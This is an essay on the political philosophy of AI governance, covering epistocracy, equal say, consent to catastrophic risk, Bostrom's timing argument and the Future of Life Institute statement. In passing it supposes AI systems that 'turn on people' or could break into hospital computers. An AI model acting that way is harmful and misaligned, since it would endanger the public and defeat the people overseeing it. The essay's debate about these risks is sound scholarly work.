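Landa and Pevnick (2019) note that most democratic theorists consider epistocracy unjustifiable because people can reasonably disagree about who is wise, and because the wise may have biases that spoil their decisions. Estlund developed the second reason against John Stuart Mill, who wanted everyone to have a vote and the well educated to have more than one. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he grants that a better educated population would probably govern itself more wisely. It does not follow that the educated part of an unevenly educated population would govern more wisely than the whole. If the people who seek out an education are more racist than others, even after receiving it, their racism might cancel out whatever they learned. Estlund calls this the demographic objection.

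One could try to correct the group's biases by choosing a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender, and also in religion if somebody objected. But Estlund points out that some biases can't be measured in practice, and that there may be others nobody has thought of. He imagines that educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated than the rest and govern like Puritans. The example is a little silly, but the suspicion is reasonable given the history of such schemes, which includes the literacy tests that kept many Black Southerners from voting.

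A panel on AI risk could fairly easily balance its members by continent and sex. It would be much harder to correct for whatever draws people to a career in AI, which might be an unusual fondness for the technology or an unusual fear of it.

The argument also applies to some opponents of the experts. Estlund rejects the idea that victims of injustice should have extra power because they understand justice best, since suffering may distort a person's judgement as well as inform it. By the same reasoning, people who have lost their jobs to AI can't use superior insight to justify a larger say, although they might justify it on the ground that they have more to lose.

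Brennan replies in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (200 Proof Liberals, 2020) that real electorates are unrepresentative too. Rich, employed and middle-aged people vote at higher rates than others, even where voting is compulsory. He describes two forms of epistocracy that he thinks would do better. In an enfranchisement lottery, the state picks voters at random and pays them to study before they vote. Under enlightened preference voting, everybody votes and takes a test of political knowledge. The government then estimates what the same public would have wanted if fully informed, correcting for the influence of demographic factors. It would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the result.

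Brennan ranks eight systems by how well they withstand the demographic objection, and he places these two first, ahead of ordinary democracy. He places last the system he had recommended in 2011, which restricts the vote to competent citizens. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, the article behind the post, he adds that the prediction of harm to disadvantaged groups rests on questionable empirical assumptions.

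Brennan is right that democrats should hold their own system to the same standard, and *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* also argues that the reasoning behind the objection generalises. But Estlund needs only a reasonable suspicion that a group might be biased, not proof. Under enlightened preference voting, somebody has to write the test and choose which factors to correct for, and citizens could reasonably suspect that person of bias. A poor voter who stays at home can also still vote next time, unlike someone whom the law excludes. And Brennan's best schemes don't do much to support AI developers' claim to decide, since a random sample of citizens who have studied the issues is very different from a company's safety team.

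### An equal say as equal treatment

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, thinks equality itself gives people a claim to a say. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the principle that justice requires institutions to advance everyone's interests equally. People with different interests live under shared rules, and they disagree about which rules would be just. Nobody can settle this neutrally, because everyone understands their own life better than other people's and tends to mistake what suits them for what is fair. So if a few people decide for the rest, they will probably make rules that favor their own interests, even if they mean well.

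Christiano also thinks that people need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals. His reason, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, is that each citizen has a fundamental interest in seeing this, given how much people differ and how fallible they are. Citizens disagree about whether each law is just, so they can't use its justice as evidence of equal treatment, but they can all see whether they had an equal say in making it. As *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarises his conclusion, democracies have a right to rule because only they publicly secure equality.

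This objection applies well to decisions about how quickly to develop AI. A man with Parkinson's disease may want new medicines soon enough to accept some danger, and the parents of a newborn may prefer to wait twenty years. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job either way. A 30-year-old researcher in San Francisco may sincerely try to weigh all their interests, but she has to guess at most of them, and her guesses are very likely to favour people like herself at times. If she decides alone, the others can't tell whether she gave their interests equal weight.

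The same principle limits what a majority may do. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano explains that democratic authority and liberal rights are both based on equality, so a democratic assembly has no authority to violate those rights. For example, a legislature that allowed AI developers to experiment on an unpopular minority could not justify its decision by pointing out that the minority had also voted.

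### Dahl and the control of nuclear weapons

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, examined the case for expert rule in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Nuclear weapons seem like an ideal case for it because they are technical, secret and extremely dangerous. Dahl used the term "guardianship", after the rulers in Plato's *Republic*, for government by a minority with special qualifications. He thought Americans had adopted a form of guardianship without really choosing to, by leaving decisions of enormous consequence to a small group of people.

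Dahl argued that such decisions require both moral and technical competence. Guardians would need to know which ends are worth pursuing, be reliably disposed to pursue them, and know how to achieve them. Training in physics or military strategy helps only with the last of these. Specialists can work out how many people a strike on a city would kill, but they don't learn from their training whether a government may threaten to kill those people to prevent a war, or how much danger it may impose on its own citizens to protect an ally.

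Scientists had disagreed in this way in 1949. A committee under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, also eminent physicists, pressed for one. Their knowledge of physics was not enough to decide whether such a weapon was moral. Similarly, an expert in testing whether a model can help make a virus has no special training in what the present generation owes to later ones.

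A course in ethics wouldn't qualify engineers as guardians, because moral philosophers disagree about ends at least as much as engineers disagree about means, and nobody has a reliable test for virtue. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Dahl as holding that the knowledge and virtue required of guardians are practically impossible to attain, and that no identifiable group has shown that it has them. Rost adds that a superintelligent AI might seem to have the required knowledge, which would raise the question of whether Dahl's critique depends on human limitations. It would depend on them only in part, because an AI could know a great deal without being good.

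Dahl accepted delegating tasks to experts. But the guardians claim a right to rule over everyone else, so they need to show that their moral judgement is much better than other people's, and a doctorate in machine learning doesn't show that. His argument doesn't imply that ordinary citizens are especially wise about morality, and it may be that nobody is.

### If experts governed better

The American philosopher Richard Arneson denies that an equal say has any value apart from its results. He argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that people should choose whichever system of government produces the morally best results over time. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. If expert rule reliably led to better and fairer results than democracy, then on his view the public would have no claim to an equal say.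 The objection that experts may favour themselves does not refute this view, because experts who did so would not be producing fairer results.

A 2016 post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians makes a similar reply to Christiano. It accepts that all citizens have equal basic moral rights, but argues that there is nothing wrongful in saying that some have worse political judgement than others. If everyone is biased, the post argues, people should compare institutions and pick the one that works better despite the bias.

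Suppose that for fifty years a panel of experts governed AI in one country and a legislature governed it in another, and that the panel's country had 100,000 fewer deaths and shared the gains more fairly. It would be hard to defend the legislature on the ground that everyone had an equal say in the decisions that led to the extra deaths, so Arneson is right about the extreme case. But if the difference were only two deaths, I suspect most people would rather keep their say. An equal say therefore seems to have some value of its own, but not enough to outweigh every possible result.

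The sixth step is much harder to reach from there, because nobody has fifty years of results for AI. Expert rule might be better, but the evidence for that would have to go beyond the experts' own opinion of their performance. People who disagree about ends would also disagree about which results were better. Some would prefer a slower and safer decade to a richer one, for example, and they could not tell from any track record whether they were right.

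Arneson's premise is also a problem for anyone who uses it to defend the present position of AI companies. If nobody has a basic right to power over others, neither do companies. They would need to show, to the same standard as voters, that leaving a decision to them produces better results than giving it to, say, a regulator.

### Companies that give no orders

Most of this philosophy concerns states, and the authority Estlund discusses works through commands. OpenAI can command only its staff and, within limits, its contractors, and it can't imprison anyone for ignoring ChatGPT. A company could therefore say that it offers a product and governs nobody, and that the objection to expert rule applies only to governments.

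In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar of the Australian National University describes one person's power over another as the ability to affect her prospects, her options, or her beliefs and desires. A person can exercise this power without giving commands, for example by breaking someone's arm. The power is greater when its effects are more serious, when they cover more of a person's life, and when a few people hold it over very many others. Lazar counts risks as well as actual harms among these effects.

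His examples are mostly search engines, social media and chatbots, but he also mentions risk, so his account can cover catastrophes. A company that releases a model able to break into a hospital's computers affects the prospects of every patient there, including those who have never heard of the company. Patients who aren't customers can't avoid the risk by cancelling a subscription.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people are put at risk and how severely. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk, but nobody thinks that pedestrians should elect drivers, because a driver endangers only a few people slightly, and public authorities set the speed limit and can take away his licence. The head of a frontier developer may affect billions of people with one decision, possibly severely.

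Lazar thinks there is a presumption against power over others, even when people use it for good ends, based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. People with power fully answer this objection only if they use it for justified purposes, follow proper procedures, and are the right people to hold it. Good results could sometimes outweigh the objection, as Arneson would want, but they don't remove it. A developer whose safety decisions all turned out well would have met Lazar's standard for purposes, but would still need to show that it was the right one to make those decisions.

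Lazar illustrates the question with smartphone apps for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. A central database would have helped public health officials trace infections but put people's privacy at risk. Google and Apple chose a decentralised system that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing, and apps had to use it to work well on their phones. The British government built a centralised app, found in tests that it recognised only about 4% of iPhones, and switched to the companies' system in June 2020. Many privacy experts thought Google and Apple had made the better choice. Lazar objects either way, because he thinks public health authorities in democracies, not the companies, had the authority to make it.

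Companies can improve their procedures without answering this complaint. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Gilad Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and gives written reasons. Abiri thinks the board can make these decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, whereas Estlund is concerned with whether it actually is.

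### What the objection requires

None of these philosophers' arguments requires a referendum on every new model, which would be absurd. Estlund doesn't even insist on equal voting power. He points out that legislators and judges have more formal power than other citizens, and that a voter in Rhode Island has more influence over the make-up of Congress than a voter in New York. He isn't sure he would want to reject either arrangement. Christiano does want citizens to have an equal say, but they can have one in choosing the people who make the rules and in debating what the rules should be.

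Giving each person a veto would go too far in the other direction. Estlund rejects unanimity because it makes unreasonable obstruction too easy and favours the status quo whether or not it is just. With AI, the effect would also depend on what people could veto. If anyone could block a release, AI companies might never release anything, while if anyone could block a regulation, those companies could go unregulated. A public body that can stop a dangerous release also has a veto, but it decides on behalf of everyone and has to answer for the decision.

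That leaves representation and the power to challenge and remove those who decide. Lazar's procedural standard includes reasons that people can understand, a chance to contest decisions, and review of those in power, with dismissal if they persistently misbehave. According to MINT Research, the site of Lazar's research group, he also argues that governing power must be something people can widely know about and challenge. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher whom Rost discusses, goes further and considers even a kindly ruler a threat to freedom if his subjects can't effectively contest what he does.

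Customers of an AI company can leave, and its board can usually dismiss the chief executive. A hospital patient who is neither a customer nor a shareholder has no such power. She needs a representative who can overrule the company. For most harms, it may be enough for a court or a new law to do this afterwards, since a chatbot that gives bad advice, for example, can be corrected. But voters killed in a catastrophe can't remove the person responsible, so for the most dangerous decisions, the public's representatives need a chance to intervene before a system is released.

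The representatives can leave the technical judgements to a testing body that answers to them. This would satisfy Dahl, and probably Estlund, as long as the legislature was reasonably democratic.

It is harder to say whose representatives these should be. Congress can speak for Americans, but a Nigerian who would face the same danger cannot vote for its members. Christiano's argument is about people who have to share a world under common rules, and a catastrophic risk from AI might put everyone alive in that position. Treaties would give the Nigerian a say only if her government took part in the negotiations and listened to her.

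## Imposing catastrophic risk without consent

The Nigerian who has no vote for Congress also has a simpler complaint. Other people are risking her life without asking her, and she needs no theory of equality to object to that. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint on everyone's behalf in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver asks them whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no.

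Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5, and sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver asked his passengers while Altman asked hardly any of the eight billion people involved. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The missing permission and the unknown odds do seem to strengthen that duty, but the larger stakes could also weaken it, because a very useful model might do far more good than saving a family five minutes.

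OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and civilisation carried on. This doesn't show that the release was an acceptable risk. In his entry on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of someone who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. It holds, but hardly anyone would conclude that the decision was right. (Häggström makes a similar point about the first atomic test in 1945, which went ahead while physicists still had slight doubts about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.)

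### How small is small enough

Häggström doesn't ask for zero risk. Anyone who crosses a street has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. He wouldn't object to a model with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, so the line must lie somewhere above that. He tries one in a million:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

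He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he treats the figure as a weighty consideration rather than a proof, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

The figure of 8,000 deaths is odd because the model would kill either nobody or everybody. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson explains when such averages are a good guide. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because there are enough accidents for chance variation to average out. It can't average out for extinction, which can happen only once.

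Hansson reports that one in a million is among the most common proposals for a individual risk of death too small to worry about. Someone might accept those odds every time she gets into a lift and still object to the same odds that everyone she knows will die on the same day. Counting expected deaths cannot account for that objection. It even rules out preferring a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty do, a preference many cautious people have.

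One could also count people who don't exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people might live on Earth in the future, and with that many lives, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour, because people alive today already have enough to lose.

### The Faust parameter

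In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, published *Should GPT exist?* In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of everyone dying amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

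Häggström describes the prize differently, as the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson expresses that hope in the same post but doesn't include it in his definition. The difference matters because a person might accept quite different odds for a cure for war than for a theory of quantum gravity. The 2% is also separate from Aaronson's estimate of how likely AI is to destroy humanity, which was also 2%. He explains in *On being wrong about AI* that he got that estimate by taking the geometric mean of what two sets of friends would consider sane, so that both would sneer at him equally.

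A Faust parameter measures how much somebody wants something. A physicist who longs to know what came before the Big Bang may accept more risk than a bus driver who wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and neither has made a mistake that the other could correct. So neither person's figure can determine how much risk the other must take, and a government couldn't solve this by collecting everyone's figures. If it adopted the median, up to half the population would face more risk than they were willing to accept, and if it adopted the lowest, the most cautious person would decide for everyone.

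Aaronson never claimed that anyone else had to accept his figure. He has since become more worried, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that governments need to be more cautious about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had responded to the original post, on Astral Codex Ten, by saying that nobody should bet everything they have, even on a great bet. He allowed exceptions for very small risks, such as the remote chance that the first vaccination would create a pathogen that killed everybody. He too therefore needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which his rule doesn't provide.

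Anyone who does draw a line has to decide whether it applies to each model or to all of them together. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. Häggström points out that after a few dozen such releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of a catastrophe within 35 releases is

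1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.51

To hold the total at 2% over all 35, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The risks are probably not independent. If the danger depends on a single fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether the usual training methods produce systems that turn on people, then 35 similar models might be hardly more dangerous than one. But each generation is more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise. The 51% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. Even so, ten companies that each took a single 2% risk would together expose everyone to a risk of about 18%, although each had stayed within the limit. Somebody would have to set a total limit and divide it among them, and no company has the standing to impose one on its competitors.

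### A veto for everyone

A patient who refuses back surgery is relying on the rule of informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this rule gives patients a veto even against many expert physicians. A natural extension of the rule to AI would require a developer to get everyone's consent.

In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argues that informed consent doesn't work when a decision-maker has to treat the affected people as a group. A surgeon can operate only on patients who agree, but an AI company can't confine the risk from a dangerous model to the people who accept it. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal would stop the project, as it would any airport, power station or vaccine factory. Anything weaker than a veto leaves people unable to opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to call it informed consent. Häggström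 accepts this argument, although it weakens his taxi comparison, because a taxi driver could ask everyone in the car.

Ordinary life would also be impossible if everyone could veto the risks that others impose on them. Hansson gives the example of a resident who forbids her neighbours to drive through town, while one of them forbids her to heat her house with coal. Eventually they would all block one another, creating "a society of stalemates".

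Saying that people have a right against large risks but not against small ones doesn't help much. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight the chance of a harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He saw no principled answer, because people who believe in such rights hold that stealing even a pin violates them, and so they have never needed to set a minimum harm. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder similarly argues that an unlimited right against imposed risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that a defender of rights can't simply allow such risks either.

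Consent must also be informed, and a developer that asked every person on Earth still couldn't tell them the odds. This needn't rule out consent, since patients do consent to experimental surgery with unknown odds, as long as the surgeon admits that they are unknown. But it does mean that a company can't just report that its tests found nothing alarming. Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but he would still refuse if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger.

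### A fair exchange of risks

In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. Anyone who imposes a risk on a particular woman, whom he calls Ms Smith, must justify exposing her specifically, and showing that the total benefits exceed the total dangers isn't enough. A polluting factory may be good for Sweden as a whole while the people next door get nearly all of the pollution and very little of the money.

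He thinks other people may expose Ms Smith to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The standard example is driving. Her neighbour endangers her when he drives to work, but she may endanger him in the same way, and both gain from living in a town with cars. They don't need each other's permission to drive, and neither has much reason to complain.

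Releasing a very capable AI model passes part of this test. The people who build it would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, so they aren't shifting the danger on to others as the factory does. But a seamstress in Dhaka can't expose OpenAI to a comparable risk in return. Whether the arrangement benefits her depends on whether she would get the medicines and wealth that AI companies promise or just lose her job. A court can also make a driver compensate someone he injures, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

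A government could make the exchange fairer for moderate risks. For example, it could tax the companies and spend the money on the people who gain least, or require developers to sell any new drugs at cost. But such compensation probably could not make a 2% chance of extinction a good deal for someone who is reasonably happy with her life as it is.

Hansson's test also leaves open who decides whether a system works to Ms Smith's advantage. Letting her decide would restore her veto, but letting an expert panel decide would mean she has to take its word about her own interests. Hansson rejects the expert panel. He lists the belief that experts should make decisions about risk among his seven myths, because such decisions involve bargaining and values that no risk analysis includes. He also observes that for someone outside the field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part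 of the danger. He thinks experts should investigate the facts and the options, and political bodies should decide. That is workable, but Ms Smith may still disagree with their decision.

### Three substitutes for asking

Using an AI company's products doesn't amount to consenting to a catastrophe. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, about one in nine of the people alive, and a company could fairly argue that they accept the risks that fall on themselves, such as bad advice about a rash. But a catastrophe would also endanger everyone else, and they haven't agreed to anything. Even the users have agreed only to use the current model, not to whatever the company builds next with their subscription fees. Refusing to use the product wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe either.

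Aaronson has a better reply to people who ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car, which all caused huge upheavals, and what right anyone has to take AI away from the people who now want it. Hardly anybody consented to the car in advance, and most people are glad to have it. But the public could see what cars did and then accept them on its own terms, by passing laws on speed limits, licences and compulsory seat belts, and nobody could do the same after an extinction.

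A second substitute is hypothetical consent, which asks what people would agree to under fair conditions. The best-known version comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it, or even how likely each position was. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi had imagined a similar choice earlier, but his people knew they had an equal chance of being anyone, and they chose the society with the best results on average. Harsanyi's people might well accept a small risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer. It is less clear what Rawls's people would do. They would want to avoid a catastrophe, but if AI is delayed, the worst position may be that of a child dying of a disease that AI could have cured.

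Hansson objects that philosophers have never shown that everyone would use the same rule for choosing under uncertainty. If everyone did, the rule itself would justify the decision, and people's hypothetical agreement would add nothing. A more basic problem is that the public can be asked, whereas doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask her.

Häggström himself prefers collective consent. He thinks AI companies need the population's agreement even if nobody dies, because their success would upend the labour market and change every part of society. He says this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

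An election differs from medical consent because the losing side has refused and has to live with the result anyway. The justification is that everyone should have an equal say, not that the losers agreed. Voters also choose between parties that differ on taxes, schools and immigration as well as AI, and they do so every few years, while companies release new models every few months, so they can't sensibly approve each model. They could instead elect people to set an overall limit on the risk and divide it among the companies, and vote them out if they did it badly. One country's voters can't consent for the rest of the world, which is why Häggström wants American regulation first and binding international agreements soon afterwards.

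Despite these faults, an election has an advantage over the other two substitutes because someone asks the public, and a "no" can change what happens.

### The people who die waiting

If one of the passengers in the taxi were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, saving five minutes might be worth a 1% chance of a crash. Nick Bostrom sees the world's position in roughly this way in his latest statement of the argument, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

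His simplest model compares building such a system at once with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the system kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

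(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%, which is still far above Aaronson's 2%. Bostrom then considers more realistic models, in which waiting makes the system safer, people care less about distant years, and ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. These changes make the best policy more cautious. In many cases he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, so that researchers can study the real system.

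Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In a forum discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it might form part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Describing it as an argument for acceleration is a little unfair, since Bostrom recommends a pause, although he does find many cases in which developers should move faster to reach that pause.

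His argument weakens the objection from consent more than Häggström allows. If a government forces developers to wait ten years for a safer system, it shortens the life of a woman with motor neurone disease without her permission. Exposing people to a new danger may differ morally from failing to rescue them from an old one, but a government that stops someone else from attempting the rescue does more than fail to help. If everyone affected must consent, those who want to wait need her consent just as those who want to hurry need everyone else's, and nobody can satisfy both requirements.

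The sick woman's claim to an early launch has limits too. A patient who takes an untested drug risks her own life, whereas launching superintelligence early would risk everyone's, and Hansson thinks it matters morally whose life one is risking. Her claim is also strong only if there is no safer way to get the cure. Bostrom accepts that it could make sense to wait much longer if less powerful AI systems or ordinary medical research produced effective treatments for ageing.

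The surgery comparison is also of limited help to developers, because even a surgeon with excellent odds needs the patient's permission. An AI launch would put eight billion people at risk, and Bostrom himself says they should want different things. The old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an early launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. His calculations could change how people vote on a launch, but they don't give a company the right to decide for them.

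The public can discuss an AI system before it is ready, so seeking consent doesn't have to delay deployment. The objection that a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths, at 170,000 a day, would hold only if the system were ready, would have prevented every one of those deaths, and went unused until the public had voted. In Bostrom's models, safety improves fastest during the pause between finishing the system and deploying it, and legislators could settle the rules for ending that pause in advance.

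## Experts on the facts, the public on the aims

If a law ended a pause once an AI system was safe enough, somebody would have to measure how safe the system was, and somebody would have to decide how safe was enough. The obvious compromise is for experts to measure the system's safety and for the public, or the people it elects, to set the standard.

Thomas Christiano, who thinks equality gives everyone a claim to a say, has developed this compromise further than most. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), he argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims of their society. These aims include the things people value for their own sake, the limits the state must respect in pursuing them, and the trade-offs when they conflict. Legislators, officials and experts then work out how to achieve them. For example, economists can estimate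 how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose, but citizens choose how many lost jobs to accept in return for better pay. In the same way, AI testers might estimate that another year of safety work would halve the chance of a disaster and delay a cancer drug by eight months, and the public could decide whether the lower risk justified the delay.

### Citizens in the driver's seat

Christiano thinks ordinary people can choose aims because they learn what they value in the course of their lives. Estimating the effects of a law is full-time work, and most people's own jobs leave them too little time for it. He argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015) that modern societies have no public standard for identifying wiser people, so the public could not easily hand the choice of aims to them. He also thinks that a choice of aims reflects the chooser's own interests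 much more than a scientific theory does, so people lose more when others make that choice for them.

Voters don't choose aims directly, though. They choose among parties that each offer a package of aims, and legislators then bargain over the result. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) sums up the proposal as letting people vote on values but not on policies, and adds that Christiano doubts voters know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one. But candidates offer aims and means together. A voter who wants to slow AI down may find that only one candidate shares her aim, and that he plans to pursue it with a tax she thinks would achieve nothing.

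Elected legislators are not experts either. Christiano answers that the expert community acts as a filter, ruling out theories without substantial support among experts. A legislator may act on any of the remaining theories, even if he can't explain why it is better than the others. Christiano admits that this leaves policy somewhat arbitrary.

That arbitrariness is tolerable for the minimum wage, because a later government can reverse a mistake, but it is harder to tolerate for catastrophic AI risk. Well-qualified people give such different estimates of the danger that the filter excludes almost nothing, and a legislator who wants a ban and one who wants to do nothing can both cite a respected scientist. They would then be choosing their facts to suit their aims, which the division of labour should prevent. Counting the experts on each side wouldn't help much. Christiano thinks a layperson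 has no good reason to side with the majority unless it is overwhelming.

Citizens also need a way to know that the experts are working for them. Christiano relies partly on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. An AI researcher explains a test result to a policy analyst, who explains it to a senator's staff, and a journalist explains it to voters. Each of them leaves something out, often the detail people would need to judge between rival theories. Shared aims make up for some of this loss, because party members can trust an economist who wants what they want. Rival parties also have experts who look for each other's mistakes, and people who make mistakes can lose their reputations or their seats.

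Leaving the facts to experts and the aims to the public works fairly well for economics, since there are economists in every party, trade union and bank. But the people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that built it. Christiano warns that expertise tends to reflect the interests of whoever pays for it, and he thinks a society needs experts with roots in many groups. AI falls well short of that, so a government that wanted his system to work would have to pay for outside experts and get them access to the models.

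Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts and officials to pursue the citizens' aims, even if citizens couldn't tell whether they were doing so. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens need reasonable confidence about this. He now thinks they can get it without becoming experts, because rival experts will raise the alarm if a party relies on seriously deficient science. But the rival experts' silence is reassuring only if they can see what is going on. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), Christiano calls his earlier model incomplete and notes that richer and better-educated people tend to have more of the knowledge behind such confidence.

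### Well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher considers the earlier choice of which facts experts should look for. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he rejected the idea of a single standard of scientific significance, as *Science and the Common Good* (2002) explains. A better battery and a treatment for a rare disease may both be worth having, but no experiment can show which should be funded.

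Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches what people with different preferences would choose in an imaginary conversation. They would learn from scientists what research could achieve, learn from one another what they need, and revise their preferences accordingly. According to *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they would have to decide how to divide resources among projects, which moral limits to place on research and how to use the results. In a review of Kitcher's later book, Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, describes two extremes that Kitcher wants to avoid. One is science that answers only to its own standards, and the other is "vulgar democracy", in which a majority of untutored citizens decides.

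On this view, whether to try to build superintelligence is a question about the research agenda, and AI researchers have no special right to answer it. Suppose a company spends twenty times as much on making its models more capable as on making them safe. Its engineers may know exactly what each dollar buys, but Kitcher would ask whether well-informed people from all parts of society would have divided the money that way.

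As with hypothetical consent, the problem is that the conversation never takes place. The company can claim that Kitcher's imaginary citizens would want a cure for cancer quickly, and a critic can claim that they would be terrified, but neither can prove it. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all, whether one starts from the traditional arguments for democracy or from Kitcher's own. The ideal is more useful as advice to ask real people after they have heard from scientists and from each other.

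### Two conditions for superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence that divides the work between experts and the public in a similar way. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and until the plan also has firm buy-in from the public. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to the institute's own account, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute also released an American poll in which 64% wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

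Requiring expert consensus protects people from a system that is more dangerous than they realise, while requiring public buy-in protects them from a system that works as its makers intended but that they don't want. Someone could be certain that a superintelligent system would obey its owners and still object to it because of who the owners were, or because she didn't want to lose a job she liked.

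Each condition is also a veto, so the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public said no, or if the public was eager but scientists were not convinced. The signatories have therefore decided in advance that everyone waits when the two groups disagree. But preferring to wait even though some patients would die waiting is itself an aim, so by the signatories' own logic the public should have a say in that too.

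The statement does not specify who would certify that either condition holds. National academies of science could assess the consensus, but they would have to decide whether "broad" meant 70% or 95%, and whether to count scientists who own shares in AI companies. Public buy-in could mean a favourable opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and these might well produce different results. It is also unclear which country's public has to agree.

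Companies could also try to create the public support they need. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing people at the company say, "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and not let them build it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) A poll taken after a large advertising campaign might mostly measure the effect of the advertising. Lobbyists would certainly try to persuade legislators too, but legislators who had questioned witnesses for a month would be harder to win over.

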